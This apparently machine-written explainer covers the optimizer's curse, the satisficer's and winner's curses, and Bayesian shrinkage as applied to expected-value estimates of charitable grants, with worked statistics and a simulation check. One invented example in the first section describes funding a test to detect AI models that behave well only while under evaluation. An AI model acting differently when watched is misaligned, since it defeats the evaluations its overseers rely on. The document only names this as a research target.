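# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage in estimates of grant value

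## What does an expected-value estimate of a grant claim?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate. It affects anyone who scores many options and picks the top scorers. Charitable funders do roughly this: they receive more proposals than they can pay for, estimate what each would achieve, and fund those with the highest estimates. Bayesian shrinkage, the usual remedy, moves each estimate toward the value typical of similar grants. Both ideas concern errors in estimates, so this section first explains what is being estimated.

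A funder's estimate of a grant's value is usually an expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50, and no other prize, has an expected value of $5. That is the average payout over a long run of tickets, although no single ticket pays $5. A funder that makes many grants, and cares more about the total good they do than about whether any one succeeds, has a fairly strong reason to rank proposals by expected value per dollar.

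### A chain of guesses

Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, describes the expected-value calculation used at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. Staff multiply the benefit per year by the years of benefit and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. They compare the result with a funding bar, the lowest value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. In its global health work the bar was slightly above 2,000, which means that each dollar should do as much good as giving $1 each to 2,000 people who earn $50,000 a year.

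Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) estimates the value of funding a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap generic drug, as an addition to standard tuberculosis treatment. Staff projected that 5.5 million patients might benefit, and guessed that 60% of them would take the drug and that it would cut their death rate by 0.6 percentage points. This would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, which they valued at $54 billion in the funder's units. They assumed that the grant would bring this benefit forward by one year, gave the trials a 40% chance of success, and put the full cost of research and rollout at $7 million. The estimated return was about 3,000, well above the funder's bar for making a grant. Some of these inputs rest on good data, but the fall in the death rate doesn't, because the purpose of the trial is to measure it.

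Grants for AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, have less data behind them. Take an invented example. A two-person team asks for $200,000 to spend a year building a test that detects whether an AI model behaves well only while it is under evaluation. The funder cares about existential catastrophe (human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin) and writes down five factors:

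| Factor | Guess |
|---|---|
| Chance that the team builds a test that works | 10% |
| Chance that the leading AI developers adopt it, if it works | 25% |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind the test guards against | 4% |
| Share of that chance which the test removes, if developers adopt it | 2% |
| Share of the benefit that would not have come about without the grant | 20% |

The product is 0.000004, a four-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures such reductions in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The grant's estimated value is 4 microdooms, or 20 microdooms per million dollars. The second and fourth factors are conditional on earlier steps going well. If the funder had estimated the chance of adoption without assuming that the test works, the multiplication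 would count the risk of technical failure twice.

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* avoids chains of this kind for individual researchers because the final number is too small to have any intuition about. It starts instead from the AI safety community as a whole, with four guessed inputs: the community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, it has 300 to 10,000 members, each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and their careers so far have lasted 3 to 7 years. With these inputs, the cost of removing 0.01% of existential risk is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. The invented grant's estimate of $5 million for the same reduction is near the low end of that range, but the top of the range is almost 700 times the bottom, so nearly any estimate would fit. No experiment can narrow the range, because nobody can rerun the world with and without the research. SoGive,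 the charity evaluator that commissioned the piece, added a note saying it suspected that all four inputs might be off.

Grantmakers make many value estimates without a spreadsheet. A grantmaker who judges that a proposal is about twice as good as the weakest one funded last year has also made a value estimate. It has the same kinds of errors as a spreadsheet estimate, but they are harder to inspect.

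### How errors compound

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, describes how large the errors are. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the values from their average, and it is roughly how far a typical value lies from that average. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The bell curve arises when many small independent influences add together.

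Grant models multiply their inputs, however, so the natural measure of error is a ratio. An estimate of a 2% chance where the right figure is 1% is wrong by a factor of two, and so is an estimate of 40% where the right figure is 20%. Logarithms turn these ratios into differences. If a factor of ten is one order of magnitude, a factor of two is almost exactly 0.3 orders of magnitude.

Suppose that the error in each of the five factors has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so that being out by a factor of two in either direction is ordinary. For guesses about AI risk this seems generous to the guesser. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the five errors add, and if they are independent their variances add as well:

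0.3² × 5 = 0.45, and √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

The standard deviation of the whole estimate's error is therefore about 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4.7. About two thirds of estimates made this way would be within that factor of the true value, and about one in twenty would be off by a factor of more than 20.

*The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* gives the general result for rough calculations of this kind. As the number of independent factors grows, the logarithm of their product approaches a normal distribution, whose variance is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. A quantity whose logarithm is normal has a lognormal distribution. On an ordinary scale it looks lopsided, with most values bunched at the low end and a long tail to the right. Five factors are not many, but if each factor's error is itself lognormal, the product's error is exactly lognormal for any number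 of factors. (A probability cannot exceed 100%, so for factors like these the lognormal is only an approximation.)

When independent estimates are multiplied, their errors partly cancel, so the spread of the product on a log scale grows with the square root of the number of factors. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* expresses this spread as the ratio of a high guess to a low one. If that ratio is 10 for each of five factors, the ratio for their product is 10 to the power √5, or about 170. Multiplying all the low guesses together and then all the high ones would give a ratio of 100,000, which is far too wide.

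The opposite mistake is to vary only one factor at a time. Another of Open Philanthropy's worked models, for a project to test paint for lead with a handheld device, gives a return of about 6,500. The funder correctly notes that the grant stays above the bar when any single factor is moved to the pessimistic end of its range. But several factors can be wrong at once. If the chance of validation, the share of countries adopting the method, its effects on the formal and informal paint markets, and the project's share of the credit are all set to their pessimistic ends, the return falls to about 650, a third of the bar. All of them are unlikely to go wrong together if the errors are independent, but it is not unusual for two or three to do so.

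The assumption of independence is probably false for AI safety grants. The same person usually guesses all five factors, often after the same conversation with the same applicant, and someone who is too hopeful about the research is likely to be too hopeful about its adoption. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the spread rises from 0.67 orders to about 1.0, a factor of ten. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it reaches 1.5 orders, a factor of more than 30. The figure of 0.67 is better read as a minimum for a model with these inputs. It also leaves out errors in the structure of the model. For example, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that a middling safety professional averts 31 microdooms under one model, while a simpler model on the same page gives 10 for one additional career.

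### Bias and noise

Noise is the scatter of errors around their average, and bias is that average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has a bias but no noise. If it instead read two kilograms heavy half the time and two kilograms light the other half, it would have noise but no bias. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for any given true value.

Evidence on optimism exists for some factors in grant estimates. Hickman reports an internal review of about 1,000 predictions that the funder's staff had logged about their grants. Events they gave about a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. Such slight optimism about the chance of success would inflate a grant's estimate by about a seventh, which is small compared with a spread of 0.67 orders of magnitude. But the review could only cover predictions that had come due, and nobody can check estimates of the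 invented grant's third and fourth factors in a similar way.

When errors multiply, estimates can be unbiased on a logarithmic scale but biased upward in ordinary units. If estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, their errors cancel on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary units they are too high on average, because an overshoot adds nine times the true value while an undershoot subtracts only nine tenths of it. For the same reason, the mean of a lognormal distribution is above its median, and the gap grows quickly with the spread. At a spread of 0.67 orders of magnitude, estimates whose logarithms are right on average will average 3.3 times the true value. To be unbiased in microdooms, the typical estimate would have to be about 30% of the true value, with rare large overshoots raising the average.

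### True value and outcome

The error in an expected-value estimate should not be measured against what the grant went on to achieve. If the invented team fails to build a working test, the grant achieves nothing, but that does not show that 4 microdooms was too high. The estimate already allowed for a 90% chance of failure, and a working test would have been worth 40 microdooms under the same model. Whether a grant succeeds or fails does not, by itself, show whether the funder judged it well. Hickman says plainly that many of the funder's grants have a high chance of delivering no value, and that the funder accepts this.

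An estimate should be measured against the grant's true value, which is the expected value that an ideal analysis of the evidence would give. The tuberculosis trial shows how this differs from the outcome. More than a year after making the grant, Open Philanthropy said it would lower the chance of success from 40% to 30%, assume that the grant speeds up adoption by three years instead of one, and expect widespread use of the drug after 18 years instead of 8. If cases fall 2% a year, as Open Philanthropy assumed, these changes together multiply the original estimate by about 1.8. They correct the analysis without showing whether the drug works. Estimation error, meaning the gap between the estimate and the true value, would exist even if nobody ever ran the trial.

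True value is harder to define for a project that happens only once. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* defines it as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Taken literally, this makes true value the same as the outcome, because unlimited money would pay for running the whole project and seeing what happens. The definition works better if only the analysis is ideal and the evidence is limited to what was available when the funder decided.

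Even so, nobody can look the number up. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, treat a person who states a probability as a measuring instrument, like a surveyor's theodolite, whose reading differs from an underlying "true" probability by a measurement error. They admit that the comparison is strained. A surveyor can measure the same angle again, whereas a person asked twice remembers the first answer. A single judgement can't be checked either. If a forecaster says that the chance of rain is two thirds, we can only gather all the days on which the forecaster said so and count how many were wet. Estimates of a grant's chance of success can also be checked only in groups, and the groups need to be large. If 20 grants each have a 10% chance of success, all 20 will fail about 12% of the time. If the real chance is 5%, all 20 will fail about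 36% of the time, so 20 failures are only weak evidence that a funder's 10% estimates were too high.

Phillips (1970), in *The 'true probability' problem*, argued that scientists should discard the idea of a true or objective probability, because a probability judgement is a feeling of uncertainty turned into a number, and such a number cannot be wrong. This may well be right as philosophy, but a funder does not need to believe that a true value exists. The funder needs to accept only that a longer and better analysis of the same evidence would have produced a different number, and that the funder cannot tell in advance whether that number would be higher or lower.

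### What an unbiased estimate promises

The error spread describes how estimates scatter around a given true value. But a funder starts with an estimate and wants to infer the true value, so it also needs to know what grants of this kind are usually worth. The prior is the distribution of true values the funder expects before seeing the estimate. Combining the prior with the estimate by Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising beliefs given evidence, produces the posterior. An estimate of 4 microdooms should lead a funder to different beliefs depending on whether such grants are commonly worth about that much or hardly any have ever been worth more than a tenth of a microdoom.

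A funder needs this step even if its estimates are unbiased. Suppose it has an unbiased estimate for each of 50 proposals and funds the one with the highest estimate. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal calls this the obvious thing to do. On average, though, the chosen proposal is worth less than its estimate. The errors in unbiased estimates average zero, so the funder might expect to receive the estimated value on average over many such choices. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a business executive who expects the same when choosing among investments, and reports that this expectation is false.

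## Why does the highest estimate overstate the grant's value?

Suppose two grants are each worth 10 microdooms, and the funder's estimate of each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely cases: both estimates are high, only the first is, only the second is, or both are low. The funder picks the grant with the higher estimate, which is 15 in three cases and 5 in the fourth, for an average of 12.5. The grant is always worth 10, so the chosen estimate is 2.5 microdooms too high on average, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

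If the funder had chosen one of the two grants in advance, that grant's estimate would have been right on average. But which grant has the higher estimate varies from case to case, and a grant is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

### The theorem

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved it in general. They showed that if a decision maker has an unbiased estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest estimate, that option's true value is on average no higher than its estimate, whatever the true values are.

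The proof takes a few lines. Let V stand for an estimate and μ for a true value. Call the chosen grant C and the truly best grant B (they may be the same grant). The funder's surprise is μ_C − V_C, which is positive if the grant is worth more than its estimate. Then

μ_C − V_C ≤ μ_B − V_C ≤ μ_B − V_B.

The first step holds because no grant is worth more than B. The second holds because the funder chose C, so no estimate is higher than V_C. B is the best grant however the estimates turn out, so μ_B − V_B averages zero over all the errors that might have occurred. The surprise on the chosen grant therefore cannot average more than zero.

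The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. It also holds for any fixed set of true values, so it needs no prior. The overstatement remains if the estimates are too high on average, as estimates that are unbiased on a log scale are when converted to ordinary units.

The average surprise is negative whenever another grant's estimate has some chance of exceeding that of a truly best grant, which is nearly always the case for noisy estimates of broadly similar grants. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that gives the same proof, states a less general condition, that the average surprise is zero only if the decision maker is certain to choose the best option. This is right when a single option is best. When options tie for best, the average surprise can be negative even though no wrong choice is possible, as in the opening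 example, where the two grants are equally good.

### How large the overstatement is

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The chance that all three estimates fall below a given level is the cube of the chance for one, which gives the whole distribution of the highest estimate. The highest estimate is below zero only one time in eight, and its average is 0.85. The expected disappointment is therefore 85% of the standard deviation, at any scale. If three grants are all worth 10 microdooms and the standard deviation of the errors is 4, the top estimate will average 13.4.

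The expected disappointment grows with the number of options because the highest error tends to be larger. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two equal options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook that gives a figure of about two for 30 options. With that many options, the chance that the top estimate is not too high is about one in a billion. The growth slows as more options are added, with about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

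Equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values spaced evenly, at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with an error spread of one. The disappointment figures in their 2006 paper were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction blames an error in their simulation. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old figures, so both sets are shown here:

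| Separation (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | As printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Disappointment falls as the true values move apart, but much more slowly than the paper first suggested. At a separation of 1.0, where neighbouring options differ by a full error spread, almost two thirds of the original disappointment remains.

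The simulation behind the old figures probably subtracted the value of the best option from the highest estimate, when it should have subtracted the value of the chosen option. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the paper's figure of 0.22. The other old figures match the same calculation to within about 0.01. But the funder chooses a different option 27% of the time, so the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, and the highest estimate overstates its value by an average of 0.54.

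The remaining 0.32 is the average regret, the value the funder loses by sometimes choosing the wrong option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing among treatments after a randomised experiment, separates regret from overstatement because regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter selects, not on its estimate. When all the options are equal, there is no regret, and the disappointment is at its largest. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse lies in the overly optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be perfectly good. The estimate still matters to a funder because it affects other decisions. A funder that believes its best grant is worth 13.4 microdooms when the true value is 10 may spend money this year that would have done more good next year.

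Reviewing more proposals worsens the curse but also tends to improve the grant a funder picks, so funders shouldn't try to escape the curse by reviewing fewer. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. Extra options help when their true values differ. If a call for proposals attracts 30 versions of the same project, the funder gets most of the disappointment and little of the benefit. *The Optimizer's Curse* finds that the effect is larger when the true values are positively correlated.

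### Errors that the estimates share

Positive correlation among the errors reduces the overestimate. If the estimates for the two earlier grants, each worth 10 microdooms, depend on the same doubtful guess, they might be either both 15 or both 5. The top estimate is then 15 half the time and 5 half the time. Its average is 10, the true value, so the funder is not disappointed on average. If one estimate were instead high exactly when the other was low, the top estimate would always be 15, and the funder's average disappointment would double to 5.

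A shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so only errors specific to each grant can change their ranking. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, showed that if the errors are normal and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, the overstatement is the same as if the errors were independent with 1 − ρ times the variance. When the true values are equal, this multiplies the expected overstatement by √(1 − ρ). With 30 equally valuable grants and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from about 2 standard deviations of the error to about 1.4.

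AI safety grants share some of their errors. In the invented grant to build a test for AI models, one of the five factors was a 4% chance of the relevant kind of catastrophe. If every proposal in the batch concerns that same catastrophe, an error in the 4% multiplies all the estimates by the same ratio and leaves their order alone. But this is only one factor in five. Leaving it out reduces the error spread from 0.67 orders of magnitude to 0.6, which is not much relief. A grantmaker who is equally hopeful about every team adds another shared error, whereas one who is charmed by particular applicants does not. (Correlation between the factors within a single grant's estimate is a different matter. It widens the error spread and so makes the curse worse.)

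A funder that ignores shared errors can overcorrect its estimates. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) simulated an investor who picks the asset with the highest Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. As the correlation between the assets' returns approached one, the raw estimate for the chosen asset became unbiased, and all the corrected estimates became too low.

### Funding everything above a bar

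Many funders support every proposal whose estimate meets a threshold, rather than choosing a single winner, and this produces the same kind of overstatement. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) named it after satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. For a grant of any given true value, the errors average zero across all the estimates the funder might make. The threshold excludes the lowest of these estimates, so the errors in the rest average more than zero. This happens even if the funder considers only one proposal.

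With normal errors, the size of the overstatement depends on how far the grant's true value lies from the bar:

| True value of the grant | Chance that its estimate clears the bar | Average overstatement if it does (in error spreads) |
|---|---|---|
| Two error spreads below the bar | 2% | 2.37 |
| One error spread below | 16% | 1.53 |
| At the bar | 50% | 0.80 |
| One error spread above | 84% | 0.29 |
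| Two error spreads above | 98% | 0.06 |

Excellent grants pass the funding bar almost regardless of errors in their estimates, so their estimates stay nearly unbiased. The overstatement is worst for funded grants that should have been rejected. A weak grant rarely passes, but if a funder receives many weak proposals and few strong ones, overestimated weak ones could make up a good part of what it funds. How often this happens depends on the prior distribution of grant value.

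Marks calls this the most general of the three curses, the other two being the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. This seems fair, since a grant that wins a contest has also cleared a bar, which is the highest estimate among its rivals. The practical difference is that shared errors move the bar in a contest but don't move a fixed bar. If a funder's guess at the chance of catastrophe is twice what it should be, every AI safety estimate doubles, more of them clear the fixed bar, and all that do contain the same inflated figure. Shared errors therefore offer no protection to a funder with a fixed bar, or to one that compares AI safety grants with global health grants.

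### Where the idea came from

The idea began in the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why oil companies had earned less than they intended from Gulf of Mexico drilling leases bought in sealed auctions. The engineers argued that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, so its estimates for the tracts it wins will be too high even if its estimates for all the tracts it bid on are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding*, an article from 1975, modeled this hypothesis formally and found that it holds much more generally. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the engineers' paper was also the first to use the term "winner's curse".

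Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the first, the winning bid exceeds the value of the tract, so the company loses money. In the second, the tract is worth less than the company's experts estimated, so the company may still make a profit, but a smaller one than it expected. The second version is close to the optimizer's curse, except that in the standard auction many bidders estimate the value of one prize, while in grantmaking one funder estimates the value of many grants. The prize goes to the highest bidder, who is often the one with the most inflated estimate. An auction also requires rivals, and a bidder who understands the problem will allow for how many there are. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" if it had won a tract against 50 others.

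A funder can suffer from both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse. If five funders assess the same proposal independently and only one likes it, that funder has in effect won an auction, regardless of what other proposals it is considering.

Brown showed in 1974 that the effect also occurs outside auctions. As Thaler summarises the argument, a firm that considers many capital projects and selects a few will tend to earn less from them than it projected, even if its projections are unbiased across all the projects it considered. A funder choosing among grants faces essentially the same problem. Rasmusen (1992) later concluded in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* that if valuations are noisy and the status quo is better than an innovation picked at random, a firm should reject any innovation that does not look substantially better than what it already does.

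In 1984, Harrison and March called the gap between result and expectation "postdecision surprise" and showed that disappointment follows from any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives. Smith and Winkler brought the idea into decision analysis in 2006, with a general proof and a Bayesian remedy. Working independently, Gelman, Rogard and Lu published a related analysis in 2007. They considered decision trees, where a planner chooses at each of many branches, and found that the natural estimate of the whole tree's value is biased because the planner selects whatever looks best at every branch. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two.

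### Regression to the mean and optimism

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. It has the same cause as the optimizer's curse, since an extreme estimate is probably due in part to an extreme error. Tan and colleagues note that the smallest estimates in a batch tend to be too low, just as the largest tend to be too high. A funder suffers the curse only because it funds the grants with the highest estimates. If it funded those with the lowest, they would turn out better than estimated on average, though the funder would do less good.

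The optimizer's curse and regression to the mean can also differ in a particular case. The theorem describes an average over many selections. Suppose that in a bad year even the highest estimate is well below what such grants are usually worth. Regression to the mean then suggests that the chosen grant is worth more than its estimate. To recognize such a case, the funder must know what these grants are usually worth, which the theorem does not require.

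Optimism is a bias in the estimates, and it affects the proposals that the funder rejects as much as those it accepts. Selection produces disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. The two effects are hard to tell apart if the funder follows up only the grants it made. The review that Hickman reports, for instance, covered predictions about the funder's own grants, so selection may account for some of their slight optimism. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, developed models that separate the two effects using the estimates for every option and the results of only the chosen ones. Their data came from 5,610 transport projects.

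Uniform bias and the effect of selection need different corrections. If all of a funder's estimates are 15% too high, the funder can reduce each by the same proportion without changing their ranking. No single percentage will remove the effect of selection, because the overstatement depends on how noisy each estimate is and on the other estimates it was compared with.

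## How does shrinking estimates change their size and order?

To correct a top estimate, a funder needs to know how much grants of that kind vary in true value and how noisy its estimates are. The proof of the optimizer's curse uses neither, so it gives the direction of the error but not its size. When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is a simple weighted average.

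### The weight on the estimate

Suppose that the true values of grants of some kind have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ_μ, the prior spread. The funder's estimate V of a grant equals its true value μ plus an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_V, the error spread. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value by the probability of getting the estimate V if the grant were really worth that much. The product of the two normal curves is proportional to

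exp[−(μ − m)²/(2σ_μ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ_V²)].

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another normal curve, and its mean lies at its peak. The derivative of the exponent is zero there, which gives

(μ − m)/σ_μ² = (V − μ)/σ_V².

Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = α × V + (1 − α) × m, where α = 1/(1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²).

The weight on the estimate, α, lies between 0 and 1. It also equals σ_μ²/(σ_μ² + σ_V²), which is the share of the variance among the estimates that comes from real differences between the grants. Only the ratio of the two spreads matters, and because the formula squares that ratio, the weight falls quickly:

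| Error spread ÷ prior spread | Weight on the estimate (α) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 10 | 1% |

Take the invented grant to build a test for AI models, which had an estimated value of 4 microdooms. If comparable grants average 1 microdoom with a prior spread of 1, and the error spread is 2, then α is 0.2 and the posterior mean is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 microdooms. The standard deviation of the posterior is σ_V√α, or about 0.9, so the estimate has hardly narrowed the funder's uncertainty. (A normal error is a poor description of a chain of multiplied guesses, and the results change a good deal when values span orders of magnitude.)

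The posterior mean already accounts for the noise in the estimate, so a funder that cares only about expected value counts that noise twice if it applies a further discount because the grant is speculative.

### Why the disappointment goes away

Smith and Winkler proposed that a decision maker calculate the posterior mean of every option and choose the highest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that this removes the expected disappointment. The estimates determine which grant the funder chooses, and the average true value of that grant, given those estimates, is its posterior mean by definition. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall. The proof works for distributions of any shape, and for correlated grants, as long as each posterior mean takes all the estimates into account.

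The same blog post shows that the funder also makes better choices on average. Given the estimates, a grant's expected value is its posterior mean, whatever rule the funder uses to pick it, so no rule can do better on average than picking the grant with the highest posterior mean.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which holds whatever the true values are, because the two arguments hold different things fixed. An unbiased estimate is right on average over the possible errors for a given true value, while a posterior mean is right on average over the possible true values for a given estimate. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning", because the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values when choosing.

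For a grant with a given true value, the posterior mean is biased toward the prior mean. If the prior mean is zero and the weight on the estimate, α, is 0.8, a grant truly worth 300 lives will have an average posterior mean of 240. On average, the funder underrates its exceptional grants and overrates its bad ones, but these errors balance out among grants with the same estimate.

Shrunken estimates still contain errors, but if the prior is right, a high posterior mean is no more likely to be too high than a low one is, so choosing the highest does not favour overestimates. Another commenter on the same post objects that shrinkage only produces new estimates, which leaves the funder with the same problem. This objection is stronger when the prior is itself a guess.

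The correction does not depend on whether the analyst chose the option in advance or because it had the highest estimate, since a posterior distribution already takes the data into account. The statistician Philip Dawid made this argument in 1994, and Lu and Deng (2016) restate it in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a version of it for experiments that must clear a threshold. The estimate alone determines whether an experiment clears the threshold, so knowing that it did adds no information about the true effect.

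Their proof assumes that each option has its own true value and its own error. It covers a company that tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, but not a company that tests one change many times and reports only the successful tests. Similarly, a funder that asks ten people to score one proposal and keeps the highest score cannot shrink that score as if it were the only one.

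### A check by simulation

titotal tried the formula on 30 imaginary interventions. Their true values had a mean of zero and a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the estimates had an error spread of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was too high by about 50 lives in the median case, or around 25%.

The formula gives nearly the same answer without a simulation. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 lives. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages 228. Since α is 0.8, the intervention with that estimate saves 183 lives on average, and the estimate overstates the true figure by an average of 46 lives, or a quarter. When titotal multiplied every estimate by 0.8, the top one was as likely to be too low as too high.

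The overstatement is smaller here than for 30 equally good options (0.9 error spreads instead of about two) because the true values differ. Comparing more interventions raises the overstatement in lives but not as a percentage. With a prior mean of zero, the average top estimate is 1/α times the average true value of the top-ranked intervention, so it is 25% too high whether the funder compares 30 interventions or 3,000.

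### What returns if the prior is wrong

The proof assumes that the funder's prior matches the actual distribution of true values. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that with a very flat prior, α is close to 1 and the funder effectively ranks raw estimates. It adds that people's priors are generally flatter than the true distribution, so some of the curse tends to remain.

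For titotal's 30 interventions, the true prior spread is 100. If the funder thinks it is 200, it uses an α of 0.94 and expects 215 lives from its top choice but gets 183, so about 70% of the original disappointment remains. If it thinks the spread is 50, it uses an α of 0.5 and expects 114 lives, 69 fewer than it gets. In both cases it funds the same intervention, because the wrong α applies equally to all of them.

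An error in the prior mean carries over to the corrected estimate, multiplied by 1 − α. If the funder sets the prior mean 50 lives too high, an estimate with an α of 0.8 ends up 10 lives too high, and one with an α of 0.2 ends up 40 lives too high. So for speculative grants, the corrected estimate depends mostly on the prior, which may have little evidence behind it.

Correlations between grants cause a different problem, because the simple formula uses only a grant's own estimate. Lu and Deng work through a case with ten options, a prior mean of zero and an error spread twice the prior spread. The true values have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if a whole field of research were more or less promising than the funder thought. When the top estimate is 3.25 prior spreads above the mean, an ordinary result in this case, the simple formula shrinks it to 0.65. The correct average is 0.40,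 because the other nine estimates must all be lower than 3.25, which suggests that the field as a whole is less promising.

If the errors are correlated and the true values are not, the simple formula shrinks the top estimate too much. High estimates for the other grants suggest that the same inflated guess raised them all, whereas low ones suggest that the top grant's lead is real. The effects of correlated errors and correlated true values cancel when the two correlations are equal. Otherwise, the funder has to calculate each posterior mean from all the estimates.

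A funder can also shrink estimates too much if it selects grants using evidence that it leaves out of the calculation. Mudd and colleagues simulated companies that launch a product change only if it improves two measures, but then estimate its effect on only one of them. The more closely the true effects on the two measures were correlated, the more the ordinary formula overcorrected. A grantmaker is in a similar position if it funds only proposals that have a high estimate and impress an outside expert, because the expert's approval is evidence of value that a formula using only the estimate leaves out.

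### Learning the prior from the estimates

A funder who is unsure of the prior can estimate it partly from the batch of proposals. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the prior mean as uncertain and gives it a prior of its own. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that Smith and Winkler's version shrinks each estimate toward a weighted average of the funder's initial prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. If most proposals in a batch look better than the funder expected, this target rises. But an optimistic assumption shared by all the estimates would raise it too.

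Empirical Bayes methods go further and estimate the whole prior from the data. The statistician Bradley Efron traces them to Herbert Robbins's idea that the entire set of estimates can help with each one. In the normal case, the variance among the estimates is the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. A funder that saw enough estimates from titotal's model would find a variance of about 12,500. If it knew that the errors had a variance of 2,500, it could subtract this to get a prior variance of 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100, without observing any true values. The funder needs to know the error variance because it cannot tell from the estimates alone how much of their variation is noise.

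*SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving an AI system's prompts, applies this method to a series of tests. Compounding the winning results gave an estimated total gain of 29.4%, which the paper describes as too optimistic. The tests had an average effect of 1.02%, an estimated prior spread of 1.88% and a typical error spread of 3.05%. These figures give an α of about 0.28, so a measured gain of 5% would shrink to about 2.1%.

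The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, is the classic method of this kind. For n estimates with the same error spread, let S be the sum of their squared distances from their mean. The estimator shrinks each one toward that mean with a weight of

α = 1 − (n − 3) × σ_V²/S.

With at least four options and normal errors, James–Stein estimates have a lower total squared error on average than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are and however they are distributed. This is surprising because the options can be unrelated. But the guarantee applies only to the total across all the options, and Efron distinguishes this overall accuracy from accuracy in an individual case. A funder cares most about the few grants at the top, and if one of them is truly exceptional, James–Stein can make its estimate worse.

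The original estimator also assumes equal error spreads, but the spreads differ in a mixture of grounded and speculative grants. Morris (2012) reviews the unequal case. Some of the methods that guarantee a lower total error in that case have a "reversed shrinkage" defect, which means they shrink noisier estimates less. Treating the true values as draws from a common prior corrects this.

Tweedie's formula, which according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) Robbins first reported in 1956, does without a normal prior. It still requires normal errors with a known spread. If f(V) is the density of the estimates, meaning how common estimates near V are, then

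posterior mean = V + σ_V² × (slope of log f at V).

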